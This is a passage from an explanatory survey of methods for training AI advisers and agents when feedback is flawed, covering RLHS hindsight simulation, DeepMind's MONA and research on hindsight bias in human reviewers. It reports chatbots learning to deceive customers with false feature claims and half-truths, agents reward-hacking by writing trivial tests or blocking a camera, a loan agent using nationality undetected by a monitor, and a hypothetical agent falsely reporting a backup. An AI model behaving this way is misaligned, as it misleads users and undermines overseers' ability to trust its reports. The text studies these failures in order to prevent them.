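| Option C | $1,438 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 |

A customer who believes the claim about B expects a score of 1 but gets −1. If she rates the chatbot before the television arrives, she may well prefer it to an honest chatbot at another shop whose cheapest 8K set costs $1,438.

Suppose instead that B has a 30% chance of having 8K. Buying it is then worth, on average,

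0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4.

If the chatbot persuades her that the chance is 95%, she expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A more persuasive chatbot could push her expectation closer to 1 without improving the television. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming for it.

Real users' ratings can also mislead because of when people give them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in live use, found that users often did not give a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question, saving it for the final answer. Models trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and this encouraged more flattery. The developers did not train directly on the predicted thumbs-ups and used them only to help rank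 candidate replies. Such ratings would put an invoice agent at a disadvantage if it stopped to ask whether any supplier delivers twice a day.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose that the conversation ends at time k and its consequences play out over the next N steps. At each step t the world is in a state s_t, the user takes an action a_t, and r(s_t, a_t) is how good this is for her. Liang and colleagues define the hindsight value of what happens as

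U = Σ γ^t × r(s_t, a_t), summed from t = k to t = k + N,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later consequences less weight. In words, it is the total benefit to the user once the consequences are known.

Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so a rating at that point has to rest on an estimate. Let z be the user's state of mind, including whatever the AI has led her to believe, and let EU(s, z) be the average value of U if the world is really in state s. There are two ways to estimate U:

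foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

expected hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

Both sums run over the possible states of the world. In the first, b(s | z) is the probability the user assigns to state s. In the second, P(s | w) is the simulator's probability for that state, given its information w. So the foresight value is how well things go on average under the user's probabilities, and the expected hindsight value is the same average under the simulator's.

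The user's state of mind still matters in the second formula because it affects what she buys. This is appropriate, since advice is supposed to influence people's choices. But the AI can no longer raise its score by making her overrate what she bought.

This works only if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the AI told the user. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. If the prompt included the chatbot's false claim about option B and the simulator treated it as true, the simulated customer would be satisfied and the claim would earn a reward again.

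The RLHS paper argues that even an inaccurate simulator gives the AI no incentive to manipulate the simulator's errors, because those errors don't depend on what the AI says. This is true, but the AI can still exploit them. For example, if the simulator wrongly treats every unlisted feature as present, training will reward a shopping chatbot for steering customers towards items with unlisted features.

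Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a rater can miss when the simulation stops early. If each step is worth between 0 and 1 to the user, the consequences after step N can change the comparison between two options by at most γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 9 under immediate feedback (N = 0) and about 1.1 after 20 steps. The proof assumes that the consequences the rater sees are accurate, so the limit does not account for simulator errors.

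### The method step by step

1. **Advice.** The user asks for help and the AI answers.
2. **Choice.** The user acts on the advice, for example by buying an item or leaving the shop.
3. **Simulated outcome.** A world model, meaning a model that predicts consequences, works out what happens next, such as whether the television has 8K.
4. **Rating.** The rater considers both the conversation and the outcome, then gives a verdict.
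5. **Training.** Engineers use the verdicts to make highly rated advice more likely.

In the experiments, an AI model played the customer, made the choice and gave the verdict, a preference between two shops. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons for each chatbot and trained on 10,000 of them. Their two main training methods were DPO, in which the chatbot learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons, and PPO, in which it writes new replies during training and a reward model scores them.

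The customer learned about either only the item it had bought (partial hindsight) or all the items on offer (full hindsight, which Liang and colleagues call "oracle" hindsight).

### What the chatbots learned

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small language models from Meta, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer. Liang and colleagues tested advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each option had a price and eight features, and the chatbot's information could list a feature as present, list it as absent or leave it out.

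Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled so that 1 is the maximum:

| Training method | When the customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
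| PPO | After partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Only a purchase without the required feature scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought a product that lacked it. They would have done better to buy nothing. PPO did significantly more damage than DPO, perhaps because a chatbot that keeps trying new replies is more likely to hit on false claims that please customers. Hindsight raised the average to 0.18, which is still far below the maximum of 1.

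A follow-up by the same group, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what chatbots trained on immediate feedback told people. It varied the information Llama-3-8B had about the cheapest item. When the required feature was unlisted, the share of replies claiming that the item had it rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% afterwards. When the feature was listed as absent, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Separate questions about what the model took to be true suggested that it no longer reported the facts faithfully, even though it had not become confused about them.

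The follow-up also found that misleading half-truths did more harm after training. A half-truth in a reply was associated with a drop in utility of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. This result is less secure than the one about false claims, because an AI judge decided which replies contained half-truths, and people given the same task often disagreed with each other.

Partial hindsight can also miss half-truths. In one scenario, two dishwashers, priced at $950 and $770, had the adjustable racks the customer needed. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, for a utility of 770 / 950 ≈ 0.81. Nothing the customer learned afterwards would have given them a reason to complain, whereas full hindsight would have revealed the cheaper machine.

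The simulator didn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own, less accurate one, average utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But the outcomes in these tests were easy to simulate, since they depended mainly on whether one item met one requirement.

The effects of shopping training also carried over to unrelated tests. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if a text contains made-up information, Llama-3-8B was right on 57% of the question-answering items before shopping training, 50% (no better than chance) after training on immediate feedback, and 58% after training with hindsight. On a privacy test from the TrustLLM benchmark, it refused 62%, 58% and 71% of requests for private information, respectively. Liang and colleagues report a similar pattern on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common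 falsehoods. The harm from immediate feedback seems to extend beyond shopping, though on HaluEval the model trained with hindsight was barely better than the original.

### Two hundred human customers

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two versions of Llama-3-8B in 10 shopping scenarios, with 10 people assigned to each version in each scenario. Participants received a requirement the item had to meet, asked the chatbot about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

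| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (item returned) | 64% | 23% |

The first rating, the kind ordinary RLHF uses, was nearly the same for both chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, it did not correlate significantly with true utility. An office that asked its clerk to rate the invoice agent's closing summary could likewise get ratings that don't reflect how useful the agent's work was.

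This is good evidence that simulated hindsight can produce advice that works better for real people, even though no people took part in the training. The published p-values, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference in utility, make the evidence look stronger than it is. Liang and colleagues generated the chatbots' replies in advance, so the ten people in a group probably read much the same text, and the comparison effectively rests on ten scenarios. Participants also didn't spend their own money or personally need the feature.

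A separate study checked whether the simulated customer was a good substitute for human raters. In 10 scenarios, each with 30 participants, the AI preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and it matched people's actions 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but a rater that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all 10 scenarios about once in 20 tries. A majority vote also doesn't show how many people disagreed. And people who know the outcome are likely to agree when shopping for a listed feature, but they may be less likely to agree about an agent's decision to skip a backup.

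### Lucky simulations

A simulated outcome can be lucky or unlucky, like a real one. Suppose an honest chatbot says that B's resolution is unlisted, and the customer buys B anyway. If the simulated television turns out not to have 8K, a rater with outcome bias may mark down the chatbot's advice even though it was good.

Showing the rater several simulated outcomes would reduce this problem and correct a less obvious one, which arises because the verdicts are comparisons. Suppose that making a backup costs the office $1 of working time, and that deleting the invoices without one has a 5% chance of losing a genuine invoice, at a cost of $1,000. The expected loss without a backup is $50, so the backup is clearly worth making.

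Suppose a rater sees one simulated outcome for each version of the run and prefers the run whose outcome is cheaper. In 95% of comparisons nothing goes wrong, and she prefers the run without a backup. The formula for reward models given earlier then makes that run's reward higher by ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9. Collecting more comparisons won't help, because each one records only which run did better, not by how much.

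If she compares average costs over several simulated outcomes, a single lost invoice is enough to make the backup look better, even in a set of 100. The chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.95^n:

| Simulated outcomes for each version | Comparisons that favour the backup |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

With 10 outcomes, training would still teach the agent to skip the backup. Liang and colleagues sample outcomes repeatedly during training, which evens out luck across many conversations, but a comparison that left out a rare loss doesn't reflect how large that loss is.

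Averaging has no effect on errors that every simulation shares. If the simulator assumes that no supplier ever delivers twice a day, a thousand simulated ledgers will all show no problems. Averaging also can't reveal harm that would come after the simulation stops, such as harm from an auditor's request a year later.

Such errors are likely to matter more in long tasks. *R-WoM* (2025) tested language models as simulators for agents that operate a computer and found that the models performed worse as they had to reason further ahead. In one example, an agent that relied on the model's own knowledge had to copy an image to the user's cursor position, but it lost track of the cursor and got stuck. The paper proposes giving the simulator relevant tutorials.

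It can also be hard to tell whether a simulator is predicting an outcome or recalling it. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) tested its simulator on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company cheated on pollution tests, with the names and year removed so that the model wouldn't recall what happened. The model's first answer missed the scheme's risks, but after reading simulated consequences it warned of legal and reputational damage. However, the scandal is so famous that a model might recognise it even without those details, and a single case can't settle whether it did.

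### From advice to longer runs

RLHS does not seem to have been tested on an agent that carries out a long series of actions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that multi-stage processes would need simulations that adapt to the situation.

The simulation is also harder to keep independent of the AI's own claims when the AI is an agent. A shop's simulator can run on a record of which television the customer bought, without using anything the chatbot said. But an invoice agent changes the ledger itself, so the simulator needs a record of the agent's actions. If that record is the agent's closing summary, a false claim to have made a backup will produce a reassuring outcome and a good rating. The simulator should therefore use the log of tool calls or a copy of the ledger.

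The closest related method, *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), trains an assistant for longer conversations. It scores a reply by sampling ways the conversation might continue with a simulated user and estimating the average result. In a study in which 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. But the simulated user reads the conversation, whereas RLHS tries to keep the conversation out of its simulation. Persuasion can't improve the part of the score that compares the finished work with a reference solution, but it might improve the part that comes from an AI judge's opinion of the conversation.

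Some methods, such as the one in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, judge an agent's steps after a real result. This avoids simulator errors, but engineers have to wait for the result and allow the agent to fail.

Some consequences arrive soon enough for an agent to learn from them while it is still working. In *ReLiveGym*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed weeks of real news, market and social media data to agents and gave some of them a daily record of their past actions and the outcomes. When agents had to predict which Reddit posts would become popular, the record raised average scores in five of six combinations of model and schedule. When they had to spot important news early, the results were mixed. Scores also varied so much between repeated runs that some of the gains could be due to chance.

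Running three copies of the agent and accepting each day's work from the copy with the best results so far improved all six averages on the Reddit task, at about 1.6 times the cost. This helped because some copies settled on a poor strategy at the start and never changed it. Running three copies did not consistently help with spotting news.

For AI that advises people, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes asking users for their judgements again as the consequences unfold. This would replace simulated consequences with real ones, but a user who answers weeks later may have forgotten why she took the advice. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) adds that developers must decide whose welfare counts and over what period. In the invoice example, a simulation that ended when the clerk was satisfied with a tidy ledger would leave out the supplier who was never paid.

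Even with a perfect simulator, rewarding an agent for good outcomes could teach it plans that its overseer does not understand, which is the objection behind MONA.

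## Approving actions without seeing their outcomes: the MONA method

One way to keep an agent from learning plans its overseer doesn't understand is to reward each action for how useful it looks to the overseer beforehand, and never for what happens later. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method builds on earlier research into whether to score a model's steps or its results.

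### Scoring steps and scoring results

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models to solve grade-school maths problems in written steps. Some models learned only from whether the final answer was right. Others learned from the steps, either by imitating human solutions or by using a reward model trained on solutions in which people had marked the first serious error.

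Both approaches got similar numbers of final answers right, but among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% contained a wrong step when the model had trained on final answers alone, compared with 3.8% when it had trained on step scores. These figures are rough because raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. One solution reached the correct total despite containing the line that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day".

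In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and trained a reward model on about 800,000 human verdicts on single steps. When choosing among many attempted solutions, the model picked a correct one for 78.2% of test problems, clearly beating a reward model trained on final results. The two models had different training data, but step scoring also did better in a smaller comparison on identical solutions, which used a large reward model in place of human labellers. Step scores show where a mistake is, which can't be learned from a wrong final answer alone.

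Both studies are evidence that precise feedback helps, but neither tested whether people can judge steps well without knowing the outcome. The people marking steps for Uesato and colleagues had a reference solution, and those working for Lightman and colleagues had the correct final answer.

### What MONA changes

Scoring each step doesn't by itself stop an agent from exploiting its reward. Suppose the invoice agent writes a program at step 3 to check the ledger for errors, and its reward at step 12 depends on that program finding none. If the program checks almost nothing, it will find no errors, and the agent will get the reward. This is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, through steps that produce that reward only in combination.

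Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it gives an action credit for everything that follows. At step i, it favours the action with the highest expected value of

r(i) + γ × r(i + 1) + γ² × r(i + 2) + …,

where r(i) is the reward at step i and γ is again the discount factor. An overseer could mark the useless program down at step 3, and the agent would still write it if the reward at step 12 was large enough.

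MONA instead favours the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval.

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the run. Later rewards don't count. The agent can still work towards a distant goal, but it learns only the preparatory steps that the overseer expects to help.

The approval must not depend on what the action led to. If the overseer waited until step 12 and then approved step 3 because the ledger had passed its check, the approval would pass the later reward back to step 3. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when approval is independent of the consequences, the agent has no incentive at any step to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by convincing the overseer that a bad action is wise. An agent could also stumble on a multi-step hack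 or carry over the habit of hacking from earlier training.

The overseer's judgement doesn't strictly limit how well the agent can perform. If approval equals the value of letting an expert take over after the action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert, because it can improve on the expert's choice at every step. With perfect approval, it will do as well as possible.

### An agent that writes the tests for its own code

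In the main coding experiment, the agent, a language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, was given a programming problem in words and wrote ten tests for the solution. A second AI model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote the code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed. To measure the code's real quality, Farquhar and colleagues also ran it on better tests that the agent never saw.

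The test-writing score had a tenth of the weight of the code score. Suppose that ten varied tests score 0.9 and the code passes seven of them. Leaving out some small penalties, the total is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.7 = 0.79.

Ten copies of one easy test might score 1, and the code would pass them all, for a total of

0.1 × 1 + 1 = 1.1.

Ordinary training therefore pushes the agent strongly towards the copies. MONA gives the test-writing step credit only for its own score. With these numbers, that score would still slightly favour the copies, but the step would no longer get credit for the large reward from passing easy tests.

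After about 500 training steps, the agent under ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked it to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it switched to code that always returned the same value. The agent trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with ordinary training and ten with MONA, using the same scores for both. Ordinary training produced higher measured reward, but MONA produced better code on the hidden tests, so choosing agents by measured reward alone would have meant choosing the worse ones.

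The experiment was favourable to MONA in some ways. The researchers built the loophole in by ignoring coverage, and an overseer who noticed it could have changed the score instead. They also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had little left to learn. An AI model gave the scores, so the experiment can't show how well a human overseer would do. MONA also can't prevent one-step hacks, such as code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

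### How far ahead to optimise

A two-step task is too short to show what happens when an agent optimises some way ahead but not to the end of the run, so Farquhar and colleagues used a simple game on a grid of 16 squares. The agent is meant to push only one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. Each box adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01, so cheating scores nearly twice as much as playing properly.

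The MONA experiments computed approval from a strategy that plays as intended, then added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. They also varied how many moves of future reward counted, from 1 (MONA) to the full 50.

With accurate approval, the agent that optimised one move ahead played as intended, and agents that looked further ahead were more likely to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent had to look further ahead to play well, but even with a lot of noise, it could perform strongly at some distance without cheating. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could look further ahead before they began to cheat. But an engineer worried about an unknown hack can't know how many steps it would take, so she would have to assume a low number.

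Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval with approval from simple models that had learned to recognise intended play and cheating:

| Training | Cheated | Played as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original researchers' data. The third is the best learned-approval result, from a run of 1,536 training steps, while the original experiment used about a million. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so the zero in that row is weak evidence of safety. The approval models had also learned what cheating looks like, whereas MONA is meant to help when the overseer doesn't know.

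### When approval comes from a simulation

Simulating the rest of the run to give the overseer better foresight can bring back the behaviour that MONA prevents. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a task where an agent summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its own summary. The applicant's nationality should have played no part, but the final score favoured decisions that used it. Ordinary training produced decisions that depended on nationality, even though a monitor found no mention of it in the summaries. MONA avoided this dependence, but it returned when the researchers calculated approval by having a fixed model finish the task and scoring the result.

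They describe six ways to decide on approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| What the overseer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the action would help her finish the task herself | She rejects plans she couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | She rejects plans whose point she can't see |
| Asks better predictors, such as traders in a prediction market | They may foresee a high score without saying that it comes from cheating |
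| Finishes the task herself in a simulation | The agent may steer her into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulation | The agent has nearly the same incentives as in ordinary training |
| Has the agent finish the real task and uses the result | This is ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases. It is less restrictive than the first, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one and carrying it out.

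An overseer can presumably still learn from experience. If a supplier complains in October, she can be more careful about approving deletions in November. But if she keeps adjusting her approval to favor whatever produced good results, and the agent keeps training on it, the results will gradually shape the agent through her approval. If those results come from a flawed check, her approval will reflect the flaw.

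### The disagreement with RLHS

Liang and colleagues, who developed RLHS, worry about a different failure. They found that chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to mislead customers, so they showed raters simulated consequences before asking for a rating. MONA's overseer has to predict the consequences without that information, so an agent can gain approval by making her too optimistic.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this. They classify misleading advice as a single-step hack and would address it with other methods, such as scalable oversight, which helps people judge work too difficult for them to assess alone. They think combining MONA with such methods will be safer than hindsight feedback for future systems far more capable than people.

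The invoice agent could fail in either way. If it falsely reports at step 12 that it made a backup, an overseer who trusts the report will approve the step, while a rater who sees a simulated complaint about a lost invoice won't. But if the agent writes a useless checking program at step 3, and the simulation ends with that program reporting no errors, the rater will reward the whole plan. Under MONA, step 3 would get no reward for the program's clean report at step 12.

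The loan result doesn't refute RLHS. The final score in that task wrongly rewarded the use of nationality, so any method that succeeded in raising it would have produced unfair decisions. In Liang and colleagues' shopping tests, the outcome was whether the customer got a suitable item at a good price, which is close to what the customer wanted. The fixed model in the loan task also relied on the agent's own summary, while RLHS is supposed to keep the AI's claims out of the simulator. It can't do so completely, because the simulated customer still has to act on the AI's advice.

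The RLHS experiments suggest a risk for MONA on tasks with only one step. These tasks have no later rewards to ignore, so MONA with a human rater is much the same as training on immediate ratings. If the rater believes whatever the chatbot tells her, MONA should produce misleading chatbots like those in the experiments. The experiments don't show that MONA fails on longer tasks.

The choice depends largely on whether you trust the measure of outcomes more than the overseer's predictions. Hindsight is better when harm reliably shows up in the result and the rater would recognise it. If an agent could tamper with the result, or the harm would come after the simulation stops, foresight is better, provided that the overseer can judge a single action without believing everything the agent says. The number of steps also matters, because an agent that gives one piece of advice has no later step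 to prepare for. Neither team tested the other's method on its own tasks, so there is no direct comparison.

Overseers can narrow the gap without simulation. For example, before approving the closing summary, an overseer could check the log for the backup that the summary mentions. This check covers only what the agent has already done, so it gives the agent no reason to plan a hack for later.

### Good actions that look bad beforehand

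MONA discourages good actions whose value the overseer can't see. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Top players took AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game for a blunder, but it later turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it, and a program trained that way would have had great difficulty learning to play it.

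In Go, a surprising move can't exploit a mistake in the scoring, because the rules define exactly who wins. In most other work, a strange action with a high reward may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and people can't always tell which. Farquhar and colleagues are willing to lose some brilliant actions to avoid those that exploit flaws. But they thought this trade was not yet worthwhile for the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring instead, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

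The invoice agent might stop before step 4 to ask the warehouse when each supplier delivers. An overseer who has never heard of double deliveries would see only a delay. MONA allows the agent to explain why it is asking, but explanations also give an agent more opportunity to talk an overseer into approving something bad.

Overseers judge precautions more favorably when they haven't seen the outcome. In the earlier example, where a $1 backup avoids a 5% risk of losing $1,000, an overseer who knows the odds should value the backup at $50 − $1 = $49 in every run, even those where nobody ends up needing it. But if she estimates the risk at below 0.1%, she will think the backup isn't worth $1.

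### Experts who know that someone is watching

Economists have studied a similar problem in people. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, modelled an expert who wants to appear competent to an employer. His main result is that seeing the consequences of the expert's decisions helps the employer, but seeing the decisions themselves can hurt the employer.

His numerical example fits a fund manager who must decide whether to buy shares. The market is equally likely to rise or fall, and half of all managers are good. Good managers always recognise a coming rise but can only guess when a fall is coming. Poor managers always guess. No manager knows which kind he is. If managers follow their own forecasts, an investor who sees both the decision and the market should put these probabilities on the manager being good:

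| | Market rises | Market falls |
|---|---|---|
| Manager bought | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Manager stayed out | 0 | 1/2 |

Buying never makes a manager look worse than staying out, and sometimes makes him look better, so a manager who expects a fall will buy anyway. When all managers do this, they are right only half the time, and the investor learns nothing about who is good.

If the investor sees only whether the decision was right, the probability that the manager is good is 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. The manager then does best by being right as often as possible, so he follows his forecast. Good managers are right 3/4 of the time and poor ones 1/2, so the average is 5/8.

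If good managers also recognised at least three quarters of coming falls, managers would do best to follow the forecast even when watched. The investor would then learn more by watching their decisions than by not watching.

In Prat's model, only the fear of failure keeps managers from conforming. If the investor never learned what the market did, they would believe that a manager who bought was good with probability 3/5, and that one who stayed out was good with probability 1/3. Prat therefore advises against revealing a decision before its consequences are known. Under MONA, by contrast, the overseer sees every action and must ignore its consequences.

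The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about the measure of success. In Prat's model, success is exactly what the employer wants, so the employer always loses when an expert ignores his private knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues assume that the measure may be flawed, in which case an agent could use its private knowledge to exploit the flaw, and preventing that means accepting some conformity. The causes of conformity also differ. A manager conforms to protect his reputation, even if the investor would have understood his reasons for acting differently, whereas an agent trained with MONA can still earn approval for an unusual action as long as the overseer sees why it would help.

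### Step scores in newer training methods

The overseer needs to see the whole run so far as well as think ahead. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that training on step scores leads to the best final result only if the scores favour the actions that produce it. It also warns that a score based only on the latest observation can miss earlier evidence. An overseer who saw only the list of marked invoices at step 7 might approve the deletion, even if a page the agent opened at step 2 had warned of double deliveries.

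A designer can add step scores without changing which plan is best by giving the agent points for reaching a promising position and taking them back if it leaves. This is useful when the final score is right, but it also preserves the incentive to hack a final score that is wrong.

A survey of agents for long tasks, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), reports that automatic step scorers tend to reward plausible-looking steps over correct ones unless something ties the scores to the facts. People showed the same weakness when they accepted Magentic-UI's wrong answers because the process seemed reasonable. One remedy in the survey is to explore several possible continuations and also check the steps themselves. MONA could safely use the step checks, but scoring a step by where its continuations end up could bring back the problem from the loan task.

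Much current work instead assigns credit in hindsight. According to *TRCA* (2026), part of the appeal is that scoring each step requires either huge numbers of human labels or many extra runs. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) avoids both by measuring how much more probability the agent's own model gives an action once the model is shown how the run ended. Actions that become more likely in hindsight get a larger share of the run's reward. A small model trained this way completed 96.4% of the household tasks in ALFWorld and 79.4% of the shopping tasks in WebShop. It beat the closest competing method by 3.6 and 0.8 percentage points, though the competitors' figures came from other papers.

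These tasks have goals that a program can check exactly, so hindsight should be safest here. Chakrabarti and Indurthi never lower the credit of any step in a successful run, to protect good actions from noisy estimates. This would be a problem in an accounts office. If the invoice agent deleted records without a backup at step 7 and the books balanced, that step could not lose credit, even if the agent had done better from the same point in runs where it made a backup.

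## Review procedures that separate the decision from its outcome

An outcome can't sway an overseer who approves an action in advance, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. It can sway a reviewer who opens the invoice agent's log in November, since she is probably opening it because the supplier complained. Some remedies try to correct her judgement after she has learned the outcome. Outcome-blind review instead withholds the outcome until she has recorded a verdict on the decision.

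### Imagining a different outcome

The oldest remedy is to have people explain how things could have turned out differently. In 1977, Slovic and Fischhoff found that people who know the result of a scientific experiment think it was more predictable than it was, and that this bias shrinks when they have to consider how the experiment might have turned out differently. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication of the bias with 608 participants (d = 0.40), but that replication does not confirm the remedy.

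Arkes and colleagues tried a similar remedy in 1988 on 194 neuropsychologists, who read a case history and estimated the probability of three diagnoses. Some of them knew the correct diagnosis and had to answer as if they didn't. Fewer people in this group showed hindsight bias if they first wrote down one reason why each diagnosis might be right.

Asking for more reasons can make the bias worse. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, gave 79 students Fischhoff's passage about the British and the Gurkhas. Most of them learned who had won, and some then listed ways the other side could have won. They all estimated the winner's chances, and those who knew the result answered as they would have without knowing it:

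| What the students did | Average estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| Read no outcome | 48.3% |
| Read the outcome | 58.2% |
| Read the outcome and listed two alternatives | 54.3% |
| Read the outcome and listed ten alternatives | 68.0% |

Trying to list ten alternatives roughly doubled the bias, from 9.9 points to 19.7. Students found the task hard, and Sanna and colleagues think the students took this as a sign that the war had few other possible outcomes. Listing two alternatives made no significant difference, but with about 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

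*Debiasing the hindsight bias* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2003) found the same backfire with two real events, a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election. It did not occur when participants blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. The backfire may help explain why the judge's warning failed in the flood trial, since the warning asked jurors to think of *all* the ways events might have gone differently.

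Giving people the counterarguments doesn't solve the problem either. Ash (2006), in *Can Exposure to Post-outcome Information "Debias" the Hindsight Bias?*, had 133 students predict the winner of a fictional tennis match or battle, then told them who had won. Some also read arguments for the winner or the loser that repeated facts from the original story. When everyone tried to remember their predictions a week later, those who had read arguments for the loser showed the most hindsight bias. They had also found the result more surprising than those who read arguments for the winner, so they may have worked harder to make sense of it.

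If an office uses this remedy at all, its review form should ask for one or two alternatives. For the invoice run, the reviewer could write down one way the deletion might have done no harm.

### Judging cases side by side

Another idea is to show the reviewer two cases together, so that she notices when an outcome is distorting her verdict. Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, tested this by asking participants to judge a person whose fair intentions led to a bad result, a person whose selfish intentions led to a good one, or both together. Participants who judged both gave the outcomes more weight than those who judged only one, although the researchers had expected the comparison to draw attention to intentions.

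The same thing happened when participants recommended how to divide money among investment managers. In the last of the five experiments, emphasising intentions to participants before they learned the outcomes helped those judging both cases overcome the bias.

One of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website about the origin of data in her joint papers, the other three co-authors say she did not collect the data for any of these five experiments. However, no independent replication seems to exist.

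The result looks inconsistent with the heart-operation research, where seeing both outcomes seemed to reduce the bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* reports that the original effect sizes ranged only from 0.21 to 0.53. The replication's were larger, though the two sets aren't strictly comparable because they use different versions of d. But the heart cases were identical except for the outcome, so anyone who noticed this could see that the ratings should be the same. In the experiments by Sezer and colleagues, the intentions also differed, and intentions are probably harder to compare than results.

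Side-by-side review also seems to help when reviewers can easily compare what they should be judging. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2016) found that evaluators relied more on individual performance and less on gender stereotypes when they compared candidates directly. Putting a failed invoice run next to a successful one may therefore do harm, unless the two runs are the same up to step 7 or the reviewer reads both decisions before seeing either result.

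### Holding people to account for the process

People also decide differently when they expect to be judged on how they decided. In a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw, business students acted as managers whose chosen product was doing badly. Those who expected to be evaluated on their decision process put less additional money into the product than those who expected to be evaluated on the results.

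This evidence is about people who make decisions. The same approach would plausibly help people who review decisions, but that is only an inference. If a clerk's manager blames her whenever a deletion she approved goes wrong, she has a reason to refuse sound deletions and to rate agents harshly after bad luck. The manager could instead check whether she opened the log, estimated the risk and gave reasons.

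As with the business judgment rule, work that only looks careful could meet this standard. The manager would have to read some of the reasons, because a completed form is weak evidence of careful work.

### Ignoring a fact and not knowing it

If researchers tell a language model to ignore a piece of information, they can measure how far the instruction falls short in a single case by asking the same model again without that information. This is hard to do with people, because a person who has learned the information still knows it when asked again.

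Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked two models for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each of the 65 scenarios had eight versions that gave the person's race and gender and one that left both out. They then measured how far the models' answers were from the answers they gave without the information:

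| What the model was told | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Not to discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| To ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
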